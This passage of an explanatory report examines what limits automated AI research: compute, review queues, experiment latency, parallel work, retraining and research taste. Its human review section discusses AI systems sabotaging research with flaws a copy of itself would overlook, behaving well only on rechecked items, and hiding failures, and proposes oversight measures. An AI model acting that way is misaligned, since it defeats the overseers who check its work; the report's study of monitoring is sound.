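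Skeptics can answer that losing labor and adding labor have different effects. A company with too few people leaves chips idle, so losing labor hurts a lot. Adding labor helps only until the experiments are as well chosen as they can be, and after that only more chips help. Defenders of the argument ask why today's companies would happen to be so close to that point. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than us could have claimed that their own companies were that close, and they would have been wrong.

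SlowCorp would be behind NormalCorp, but it is also hard to guess by how much, and the estimate for AutomatedCorp depends on that guess. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, and nobody has developed methods for working with so many chips per person. If AI research had always been so short of people, companies would have put far more effort into automated searches and into training runs that finish in a day.

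Another objection is that AutomatedCorp's huge staff would duplicate work. A thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Under one of the harshest penalties economists use for this, 50 times as many workers count as only about five times as many. But AutomatedCorp's researchers would still be faster and better, so the objection supports an estimated speedup of perhaps 10 times rather than 20. It gives little support to the view that compute would hold progress to two or three times its current speed.

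### What AI researchers expected

Forethought's interviewers gave the five researchers a similar scenario, in which 30 AI copies replace each employee and think 30 times as fast. This makes 900 times as much labor, while compute keeps growing at its recent rate. Most of the researchers said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so extra labor wouldn't produce an enormous speedup.

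Their numbers varied widely. In the table below, the gains from bug-free, better designed and smaller experiments apply to the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Overall pace of AI progress | No bugs | Better designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better allocation of people and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5–3x | 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.05x | 1.2x |
| 2 | About 3x | 1.5–2x | Less than from fixing bugs | More than from fixing bugs | About the same as from fixing bugs |
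| 3 | 20x | 2–5x | 2–4x | 10x | 10–100x |
| 4 | 2.5–10x | 2–5x | 2–5x | "Massively" faster | Little effect |
| 5 | 3–10x | 1.05x | 1.1–1.15x | 1.15–1.2x | 1.05x |

The interviewees' estimates of overall progress vary too widely to settle the argument about σ. With equal weights and fixed compute, 900 times the labor gives a speedup of 2 if σ is 0.5, about 10 if σ is 0.83, and 30 if σ is 1. The estimates run from 1.5 to 20, which covers nearly all of that range. They also came from a small group that Forethought reached through professional contacts, and they are now more than two and a half years old.

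The researchers agreed more about where the gains would come from. They expected small experiments to benefit more than large ones, because coding time often limits small experiments. Teams already remove most bugs at small scale before they start a large run, so large runs lose little time to bugs. One interviewee thought the gain would be significant if "bug" also covered a well-coded experiment on the wrong question.

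### Getting more from the same chips

A company can get more research out of the same chips, and the largest possible gain comes from smaller runs. A company that can learn as much from a test at a thousandth of frontier scale as from one at a hundredth can run ten times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu's model includes this as a multiplier on the number of experiments. A constant multiplier doesn't affect whether compute becomes a bottleneck, but the bottleneck recedes if AI researchers keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small-scale ones. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but they may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales.

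**Stopping experiments early** also saves compute. If 80% of ideas fail and a good researcher can recognize a failure after a fifth of the run, the average experiment takes 36% of the compute it would otherwise need, and the company can run 2.8 times as many. However, researchers will sometimes abandon an idea that starts badly but would have succeeded in the end.

**Avoiding mistakes** matters more for AI agents than for experienced human teams. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova et al., 2026) used a simulated GPU to measure how agents spend their computing time on research tasks. The agents spent 52% of it on work that the answer needed and 22% on unnecessary work, and they left the GPUs idle for the other 26%. Telling the agents to hurry or to keep every GPU busy didn't fix this, but a program that combined prompts with fixed rules removed over 80% of the extra time. Eliminating all the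 waste would yield only about 1.9 times as much useful work from each chip, and a company could make that gain only once. Well-run systems also have less to gain. In *Athanor*, GPUs sat idle waiting for their agents for less than 1% of GPU hours.

A company can also **move compute to experiments from other uses**. If OpenAI's 2024 split is typical, skipping final training runs would add only about 11% to experiment compute. The company could take chips that serve customers, but it would lose revenue that could have paid for more chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that runs coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so AI labor and experiments increasingly compete for the same chips. People disagree about how much extra research compute contributed to Anthropic's faster progress in 2026.

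Another option is to aim for a smaller final model. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run a tenth of the size gives up about two years of algorithmic progress. A company that could improve algorithms ten times as fast at the smaller scale would make that up in under three months. This works only if the improvements carry over when the company scales up again.

The last option is **research that needs little compute**. One interviewee said that fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model for a particular use, uses a small fraction of compute, and that a shortage of talent limits it more than compute does. The interviewee also thought that plentiful AI labor could find better prompts and build better software around existing models. AI workers could write high-quality training data for the next model too, though training on it would still take chips.

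Compute may not be what limits weaker AI researchers, because until they can design good experiments, more compute may mostly let them run more bad ones. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) moved agents that write whole research papers from older GPUs to much faster ones, with a matched budget. The average score an automated reviewer gave their papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, and the study attributes the lack of improvement to poor experiment design. Automated reviewers in the study rated AI-written papers higher than human reviewers did, so a change this small may mean nothing.

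## Human review

Even with plenty of code and chips, a company has to decide which results to believe. People do much of the checking this requires, and their number doesn't rise when AI produces more for them to check.

### What people check

The most familiar kind of human review is code review. An engineer, or an AI working for one, proposes a change to the shared codebase as a pull request, and someone else reads it before it merges. People also check experimental results, since a bug can raise a model's score as easily as a good idea can. They decide how to divide compute among teams and whether to launch a training run or release a model. For safety, they check whether the AI did what they asked, whether it tampered with a test or hid a failure, and whether a new model is dangerous.

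*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats all of this as oversight, defined as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Oversight demand is how much checking the work needs. Oversight capacity is how much checking a company could do with its expertise, staff and tools. The oversight gap is the difference between the checking needed and the checking done.

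Automation can increase the need for human review while reducing people's capacity to do it. AI researchers produce more code, experiments and decisions per day, and they may make more mistakes than people. Decisions also matter more when progress is faster, because training the next model could bring a larger jump in capabilities than it would today. But a company that needs fewer people to do its research has fewer people to check it, and researchers who no longer do the work themselves lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. One employee quoted by Anthropic described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

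Hiring more reviewers helps, but they have to learn the codebase before they are much use, and AI output can grow faster than a company can train them.

### How a review queue grows

Suppose a reviewer can handle 10 items a day. Items arrive at random, some take longer than others, and the reviewer works through them in order. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review, in days, is

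time in the system = 1 / (capacity per day − arrivals per day)

| Items arriving per day | Average time in the system | Average number of items in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

For a reviewer who can handle 10 items a day, going from 8 arrivals a day to 9.5 adds only 19% more work, but each item takes four times as long to get through. At 12 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by two items every day and reaches six days' work after 30 working days. At 8 a day, the reviewer is idle a fifth of the time. That slack keeps the queue short, so filling it with other tasks will make the queue longer.

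AI raises arrivals by producing more pull requests, and lowers capacity by making them longer or less familiar. If each review takes 25% longer, a reviewer's capacity falls from 10 a day to 8, and a reviewer who comfortably handled 8 arrivals a day now has a backlog that never clears.

If two reviewers share one queue with 19 arrivals a day, the average time is about one day, instead of two with separate queues, because neither sits idle while the other has work waiting. But their combined capacity is still 20 a day, and sharing only works if both understand all of the code.

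### Evidence from software teams

Most of the measurements come from ordinary software companies, not AI companies. John Wang, the technology chief of Assembled, reports in *Code review bottlenecks* (2026) that the company's median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16 after engineers adopted coding agents. Engineers opened more pull requests but merged only slightly more. In the queueing model, the average wait before a review starts rises by a similar factor, from 0.4 to 1.9 days, when arrivals go from 8 to 9.5 a day. So if reviewers were already busy, a fifth more code would be enough to cause a jump like Assembled's.

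The largest gains from AI also shrink between writing code and releasing software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where much of the world's software is built. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows output after adopting all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone), relative to output without them.

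| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human work at the later stages and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and that work. With equal weights on both, the formula for partial replacement would limit the gain at any one stage to 1.26 times, however much code AI wrote. Pull requests rose by more than that because agents also do some of the later work. Kwa inferred a higher value, at least 0.5, from the code that Anthropic's engineers merged, but merging comes before release, so this figure leaves out some of the human work. Neither estimate isolates review, because the human work before a release also includes testing and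 deciding what to ship. The GitHub data also come mostly from public projects.

Vendors of engineering software have measured review more directly. Philipp Dubach cites 2025 data from one of them, Faros AI, on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, their pull requests were 154% larger, and their review time was 91% longer. These teams may also have differed from the others in ways besides AI use. In 2026, Faros followed 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high AI use. Addy Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports that their code churn, a measure of how much code developers rewrite or delete, rose by 861%.

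The evidence on errors is mixed. The 2025 Faros data show only 9% more bugs. An analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human code, a fairly small difference. The gap is much larger in a benchmark from the vendor LinearB, reported by Larridin, where 32.7% of AI-generated pull requests merged within 30 days, against 84.4% of those written by hand. But a low merge rate may not mean the code is bad. An AI attempt takes little effort, so people may submit more speculative changes and abandon them more readily.

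Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton have studied a much larger sample of companies. In an early version of their study, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, AI made coding faster and didn't seem to reduce quality, according to Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied the data. By November 2026 the sample had grown to 720,542 engineers at 655 companies. In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Woodruff (2026) cites the new version in support of the view that developers now produce code faster than they can read it.

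In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the 45% figure deserves some caution.

One small team found no such problem. At Trellis (2026), merged pull requests rose 55% while human review comments rose only 19%, so each pull request received about 23% fewer comments on average. The months of heaviest AI use brought no extra friction per pull request. Comment counts can't show whether the code became cleaner or reviewers read it less carefully.

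### Skipping review

A company can immediately remove the limit that human review places on AI research by deciding not to check the work, since a pull request can merge without review. Doing so leads to undetected errors or unsafe models. Companies can't remove the limits set by compute and experiment time this way, because experiments need chips and time to run.

The temptation to skip review can be strong. The company in the earlier example could review 200 experiments a month but had enough labor and chips to run 345 by month 12, so dropping review would have raised its output by 72%. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of results are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of the wrong ones. With review, the company gets 180 correct results and 6 undetected errors. Without it, the company gets about 310 correct results and 34 or 35 undetected errors. Skipping review is therefore better unless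 an undetected error does more harm than four or five correct results do good. An error in a minor tool probably doesn't do that much harm, but an error in a result that determines how the company trains its next model, or in a safety test that clears a dangerous model, easily could.

Many developers already skip human review of AI-generated code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared AI-generated and human-written pull requests in the same GitHub projects. Most of the AI-generated ones got no review, and other AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. When people took part, they were often steering the agent rather than judging its code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that developers close most pull requests co-written by a person and an AI without any explicit review, possibly because these changes tend to be easy.

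AI companies may skimp on review too. Anthropic reported in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) that its code output per engineer had tripled in a year, and that only 16% of its pull requests got substantive comments before it introduced an AI reviewer. Some of the others may not have needed comments, but customers told Anthropic that many of their own pull requests were skimmed rather than read closely.

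Skipping reviews also makes the human review bottleneck harder to see, because no queue forms. A company that skims everything appears to be limited only by compute, and the resulting bugs and false findings show up later. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation that AI companies could track, six of which would help to reveal this problem.

| Measure | What the company would record | How it could mislead |
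|---|---|---|
| Oversight red-teaming | How often its checks catch an AI that testers have told to sabotage research | Doesn't show whether an AI would try this unprompted |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How much AI shaped choices such as launching a training run, and how people oversaw it | Staff may understate the AI's role |
| Researcher time allocation | Hours spent reviewing AI output, from time-tracking software | Hours don't show how closely people looked |
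| Oversight retrospectives | The share of AI outputs with defects, by level of review, and when someone found them | Some defects surface late, and people disagree about what counts as one |
| AI subversion incidents | Real cases in which an AI sabotaged work or hid misbehavior | Misses any AI that evades detection |
| AI permission lists | Which actions AI may take, and which need human approval | People may approve without reading |

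The retrospectives come closest to showing whether review is worth the effort. If unreviewed work turned out no worse than reviewed work, the company could safely check less. But reviewers usually spend their time on the riskiest changes, so a fair comparison would require the company to randomize which outputs get reviewed. The proposal to use randomly selected outputs helps, but it doesn't go that far. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect these retrospectives to take more effort than the other oversight measures, and companies may not want to publish what they find.

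### AI reviewers

AI could also do the reviewing. After Anthropic put its AI reviewer on nearly every pull request, the share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The reviewer is a team of agents that look for bugs, try to rule out false alarms and rank the rest by severity. It finds something in 84% of pull requests that change more than 1,000 lines. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. Anthropic later estimated that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs.

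An AI that approves some changes itself can also clear a backlog. If it safely handles a third of 12 daily arrivals, 8 remain for the human reviewer and the average time drops to half a day. Assembled built an AI reviewer that approves low-risk changes, and John Wang described the early results as very promising. At Anthropic, people still approved every change as of March 2026, so its AI reviewer made each human review easier but did not reduce the number of reviews.

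AI reviewers also have advantages over human ones. AI systems leave detailed logs of their work, and a company can monitor them continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with human staff. More capable systems might also make fewer mistakes and need less checking. According to Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judged which attempts succeeded.

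Automated review moves some of the burden from people to compute. Anthropic's reviews cost $15–25 each on average, so a thousand a day would cost roughly $20,000. That's small next to engineers' salaries, but the reviews use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

One argument against relying on AI reviewers is that they miss bugs. Fewer than 1% of findings were wrong, but that figure doesn't count missed bugs, and two-thirds of the bugs in Anthropic's test would still have got through. The reviewer may also share the author's blind spots. When two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, 9% get past both if their misses are independent, but 30% do if they miss the same ones. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents worked at organizations that rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote.

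Deliberate deception would be worse than a shared blind spot. An AI that wanted to sabotage research could write a flaw that it expected a copy of itself to ignore, and a company that had stopped reading the code might never notice. People would then have to spend time checking the AI reviewers. To be 95% confident that a reviewer lets a serious problem through in fewer than 1 in 1,000 items, they would have to recheck about 3,000 randomly chosen items and find none. At 10 a day, that would take one person 300 days, even if that person never missed a problem. Much of this would have to be repeated for each new model. And an AI that could tell which items people were going to recheck might behave well only on those.

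Distrust could even delay the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its human engineers than its coding AI. Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, suggested in August 2026 that "epistemics and alignment" could plausibly be the bottleneck to reaching it. Epistemics here means roughly how well an AI judges what is true and how confident to be, and alignment means whether it pursues what its developers intend. An AI might write excellent code but still need people to check whether it had tested its work honestly.

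Halstead noted the objection that these problems already hold coding uplift down, so a forecast that extends the uplift trend already accounts for them. But if trustworthiness and technical skill can't easily replace each other, and trustworthiness improves more slowly, the trend could slow once trustworthiness becomes the scarcer of the two. Given this and other uncertainties, Halstead gave a 60% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030, compared with 70% from the group's model. Any such delay now looks likely to be short in the group's view, since Halstead co-wrote the November update, which forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

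## Experiment latency and work that must be done in sequence

Even a company with plenty of chips and reviewers has to wait for its experiments to finish. If ten experiments take three days each, and each depends on the result of the one before, they take 30 days however many chips the company owns.

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one AI agent spend about ten weeks improving the design of an image-recognition model. The agent ran roughly 100 experiments one at a time and kept a change only if it beat the best design so far. The project used about 2,400 GPU-hours, which 100 GPUs could supply in a day. Working in sequence was partly a choice, because Safdar and Saadeldin wanted to know exactly which change caused each result. However, one early idea produced about 80% of the accuracy gain on one benchmark, so a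 batch of parallel tests might have found most of that gain much sooner.

Agents that write whole research papers also spend most of their time on experiments. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, the experiment stage took 67–83% of the clock time, so an agent that did everything else instantly would finish only 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast.

An AI that works 30 times as fast as a person could do 420 days of a person's work during a 14-day training run. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent stopped working whenever it submitted a job and started again when the job ended. A fast AI could instead use the wait to write a follow-up experiment for every likely result, so that the next run starts as soon as the last one ends, but each run would still take 14 days.

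### Using more chips to save time

A company can shorten a single training run by using more chips, up to a point. In each step of training, the chips process a batch of examples and update the model, and the next step starts from that update. More chips can share the batch, but they have to exchange results before each update, which takes time. The company can also use larger batches and take fewer steps, but beyond some size, making batches larger barely reduces the number of steps needed.

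The table applies Amdahl's law to a made-up 14-day run in which 13 days of the work divide perfectly among the chips and one day can't be divided.

| Number of chips | Length of run | Compute used |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 14 days | 1x |
| 2 times as many | 7.5 days | 1.07x |
| 10 times as many | 2.3 days | 1.64x |
| 100 times as many | 1.13 days | 8.1x |

The first doubling of chips nearly halves the wait and uses little extra compute. With 100 times as many chips, the run uses eight times as much compute and still takes more than a day. A company that is short of compute can't run many experiments like that.

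Companies can also shorten a sequence by running experiments before they know which ones they will need. For example, a company might be searching for the best of 1,024 settings, using three-day experiments that each show only whether the best setting is above or below a chosen point. Testing one point at a time takes ten rounds, because each result halves the range.

| Rounds | Experiments per round | Total experiments | Time |
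|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 30 days |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 15 days |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 6 days |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 3 days |

Cutting the time from 30 days to 15 takes only five more experiments, but cutting it from six days to three takes 961 more. The company also has to know the possible next steps in advance. If a surprising result suggests an experiment that nobody had thought of, the company can't use extra chips to start it earlier.

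In the usual setup, a research agent stalls while an expensive experiment runs on its one GPU. *AIRA_2* (2026) let agents launch new experiments without waiting, and eight GPUs then completed about eight times as many. But an experiment that starts before the last result arrives can't use that result, so eight times as many experiments may not produce eight times as much progress.

### Why adding researchers has diminishing returns

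Researchers working at the same time may duplicate each other's work, as in the AutomatedCorp example. If 100 researchers each pick at random from 100 equally promising ideas, they will test only about 63 of the ideas. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect and usually model it by raising the number of researchers to a power λ of at most 1. The AutomatedCorp example implies a λ of about 0.4, which is a harsh penalty.

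A company can avoid duplication by assigning people to different ideas, but then someone must track what everyone is doing, pass on results and make sure that separate improvements work together.

Small groups of AI agents seem to lose relatively little speed when they work in parallel. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) had ten agents submit training experiments and share what they learned. Agents with specialist roles completed 18.15 trials an hour, about 80% of the ideal tenfold speedup over one agent. Without the roles, they completed 16.79, or 74%. These figures count finished trials, so they leave out any loss from agents testing similar ideas.

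The same figures imply that a lone agent finished about one trial every 26 minutes, although each run had a time budget of only ten minutes. According to the paper, the rest of the time went to evaluation, queueing and logging. Some of the latency in AI research may therefore come from slow processes around the experiment, which a company can fix without faster chips.

### Trammell's model of parallel research

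In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that it is implausible that enough researchers could make technology advance as fast as anyone likes. Most economic models of research allow for this, even though they include the stepping-on-toes effect. If thousands of today's engineers joined a robot factory, they still couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds.

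Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, therefore adds a ceiling to the standard model:

effective research input = the smaller of R and P

R is the raw research input, such as the number of AI researchers. P is how much of that input the company can use at once, which depends on what Trammell calls "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is one example. A simulator that let the factory's engineers test many changes at once would be another.

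The key parameter is how quickly better technology raises P. Trammell distinguishes three cases, all assuming that research is fully automated and that progress would keep accelerating if there were no ceiling.

| How fast the ceiling rises | What happens to progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research input | It runs away, as in the standard model |
| Faster than technology itself, but slower than research input | It runs away, but more slowly |
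| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | It may get faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

Past data may be of little help in determining which case applies. For example, suppose the ceiling on a company's usable research input starts at 20 times today's input and rises tenfold over a year, while automation raises the input itself 1,000-fold. For nearly eight months the ceiling has no effect, and progress looks as the standard model predicts. By the end of the year, the company has 1,000 times its original input but can use only 200 times the original amount.

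AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs directly. Automation might therefore cause a large, sudden increase in the ceiling on how many researchers a company can use. But copies of one model tend to share the same biases, which makes duplicated work more likely. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. Even at that ceiling, AI could still speed up research by making each researcher smarter.

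Trammell concludes that these limits help determine whether and when an explosion happens, not that they will prevent or even delay one. Hardly anyone has tried to measure them. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem and the same amount of time, to find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. The problem could be, for instance, making a small language model train faster. The results from ten agents are a start, but they provide little evidence about how a million would perform.

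### Waiting for a new model

Some software improvements help right away, such as better prompts or cheaper ways to run an existing model. Others change how a model learns and help only once the company has trained a new one. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, the software feedback loop has a shorter delay than those in chip design and chip production, and most of that delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a leading model.

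Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining slows the acceleration of AI progress. It roughly assumes that AI software must double in efficiency five times before AI research goes twice as fast. To double the speed of the whole cycle, an AI company must also halve its training time. This takes a sixth doubling, used to train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its speed takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling of efficiency were enough without retraining, the company would need two with it.

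This assumes that the company can spread the smaller run across the same chips efficiently. If it can't, retraining could slow progress much more.

A second calculation gives a larger delay. It starts when AI has just taken over AI research and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The explosion ends when modeled capability becomes infinite, which stands in for whatever limit progress would actually reach.

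| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | Length of explosion without retraining | With retraining, if the first run takes 100 days | With retraining, if it takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

The delay is larger here because training still takes 100 or 30 days when the explosion begins, whereas the 20% estimate assumes that companies shorten their runs gradually beforehand. Part of the delay may come from a lack of compute, since the version with retraining sets aside half for training. The note concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months if training still takes three months when it starts, unless improvements that don't need retraining are large.

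Epoch AI found in July 2025 that training times for leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and projected that they would reach nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that probably aren't worthwhile. A company could use shorter runs to improve its models more often, but each run would use less compute and produce a somewhat less capable model.

Retraining isn't the only way to improve a model. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine retraining and the cost of experiments as possible bottlenecks, and find that workarounds could allow runaway progress. For example, Chan and colleagues note that a company could keep improving the same model after its main training run. But they consider it unclear how far this can go, and say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training will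 limit progress.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, looks at the problem more generally, using what he calls generation time, the time it takes for an improvement in AI to feed into the next one. In a model Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, each doubling of computer speed halves the time needed for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, so an infinite number would fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than a month, the doublings stop speeding up shortly before the four years are over and continue at one a month, a 4,096-fold gain in speed each year.

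A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth but still allows extremely fast growth. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some loops, such as an agent improving the software it runs in, take only seconds, but he expects their gains to run out quickly if the underlying model doesn't change. He suggests that governments might require leading companies to report how long their generations take, especially the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

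Forecasters have started to include the retraining delay. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model didn't account for the time it takes to train a model with new algorithms. Lifland and colleagues then changed it to simulate the leading company's training run, which made the takeoff after the Automated Coder somewhat slower and a very fast one less likely. They acknowledged that the AI Futures Model might be missing similar steps. Halstead adjusted his forecast for this by assuming a 25% chance that such steps would keep AI from matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks until at least six months after the Automated Coder.

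### When latency binds before compute

Whether latency or compute limits a company's research depends mainly on how many independent lines of research it has. If each experiment takes three days and a line of research runs them one at a time, it can use at most ten experiments a month. The company in the earlier example had enough chips for 345 experiments a month by month 12. With 50 lines, it could use 500 experiments a month, so compute would be the limit. With 20 lines, it could use only 200, so latency would be the limit and about 40% of the chips would be idle, unless the company used them to shorten runs or to test several possible next steps at once. The two limits are equal at about 35 lines.

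This suggests that compute will usually be the main bottleneck while companies are exploring many ideas at once, and it would remain so if AI researchers came up with more ideas worth testing. Latency is more likely to be the main bottleneck when a company has plenty of chips but only a few important questions, each of which depends on the answer to the last. Experiments that use less compute can also shift the bottleneck from compute to latency, although smaller runs often finish sooner too.

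Latency also matters more when there is less time. The company with one week and 500 million chips in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* couldn't finish a two-week experiment unless it could spread the work over more chips. A three-month training run would take up 5% of a five-year takeoff but half of a six-month one. In a fast takeoff, a company might therefore be short of compute for testing ideas and also have to wait for its next model to benefit from the ideas that worked.

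## Ideas, research taste and ground truth

Extra chips and shorter runs help only if the experiments are worth running and the company can interpret the results. This last bottleneck consists of three limits, which people often describe together as a shortage of good ideas. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Researchers differ in how well they choose among the ideas that remain. And for some research, nobody has a reliable way to tell whether the result is right.

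Suppose a company tests 100 ideas a month, and 10 of them would improve its models. Its test approves 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones.

| Situation | Good ideas tested | Good ideas adopted | Bad ideas adopted | Share of adopted ideas that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Good ideas become half as common | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 32% |
| Researchers choose twice as well | 20 | 18 | 8 | 69% |
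| The test is no better than a coin flip | 10 | 5 | 45 | 10% |

Scarcer ideas and better choices change how many good ideas get tested. A bad test changes what the company believes afterwards, and its later research builds on those beliefs. Hiring more reviewers helps when people are too busy to check results, but it doesn't fix a bad test if every reviewer would also be guessing. The limits also interact. When good ideas become rarer, a larger share of what the same test approves is false alarms, so its results are less trustworthy.

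### Harder ideas and the returns to research effort

Research productivity has fallen for decades while the number of researchers has grown. Iyer's *Does AI speed up research?* illustrates how this affects AI agents with a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, in which a person and a robot pick apples from the same tree. The robot is cheaper but reaches only the lower branches. As of March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about one week of a professional's labor, but running an agent twice didn't yield two weeks' worth.

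Whether harder ideas slow progress depends on how fast the research workforce grows. The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before.

Now suppose AI does all the research and the company never buys another chip. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort accumulates twice as fast. The time needed for each doubling therefore changes by

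time for the next doubling / time for this one = 2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 2, the next doubling takes 1.41 times the effort, but twice as many researchers work on it, so it takes only 0.71 times as long. If r is 1, the effort and the number of researchers both double, so the next doubling takes just as long as the last. If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times the effort and twice as long.

| r | Effort for each doubling, relative to the last | Length of first four doublings, in months |
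|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41x | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1.2 | 1.78x | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 |
| 1 | 2x | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.6 | 3.17x | 12, 19, 30, 48 |

Ideas get harder to find in every row. An r above 1 means only that the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty does. Small differences in r greatly change the timeline. If nothing else intervened, all the doublings, including the first, would take about three and a half years at r = 2 and about nine years at r = 1.2.

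The calculation assumes that research grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers, which wouldn't hold if compute makes up as much of the research input as Ho and Whitfill estimate. Forethought's forecasts of a software intelligence explosion depend heavily on r, so they also need an assumption about how research scales with the number of AI researchers.

### The taste-only singularity

Once chips limit how many experiments a company can run, faster progress has to come from learning more per experiment. That makes research taste more important than the number of AI researchers. The AI Futures Project builds its takeoff forecast around this point. In its model, automated coding lets a company carry out experiments faster, but this gain fades as compute becomes scarce. Automated taste improves the company's research directions, its choice of experiments and the lessons it draws from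 them.

Better research taste speeds up software progress, which produces AIs with better taste. A "taste-only singularity" happens if this loop makes each doubling of AI capabilities take less time than the last, without help from extra chips or better coding. Whether it happens depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how quickly taste improves for a given amount of research input.

In the model's median case, taste does not improve fast enough to sustain the pace, and each doubling of AI R&D uplift takes 20% longer than the one before. A 12-month doubling would be followed by one of 14.4 months and then one of 17.3. This corresponds to an r of about 0.8 in the arithmetic above. But the doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, so the median is a poor guide to the range of outcomes.

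One reason to doubt this loop is that taste may itself depend on compute. Iyer reports that Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks taste depends mostly on training data and on how much a researcher learns from each example. If so, researchers build taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and some of it goes out of date as the field moves on. A company that can run few experiments would then also lack the experience that improves its taste, unless its AIs learn much more from each result than people do.

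### Measuring taste where results are easy to check

The AI Futures Project's parameters for taste were largely guesses when it published the model. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) have since measured part of taste for P-Zero Research, using a test that separates it from coding. One AI, the Researcher, designs experiments and interprets their results but can't write or run experiment code. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, does the coding and reports back. The Researcher gets up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip, to be used within 120 hours. The eight tasks cover areas such as choosing training data and modeling human preferences.

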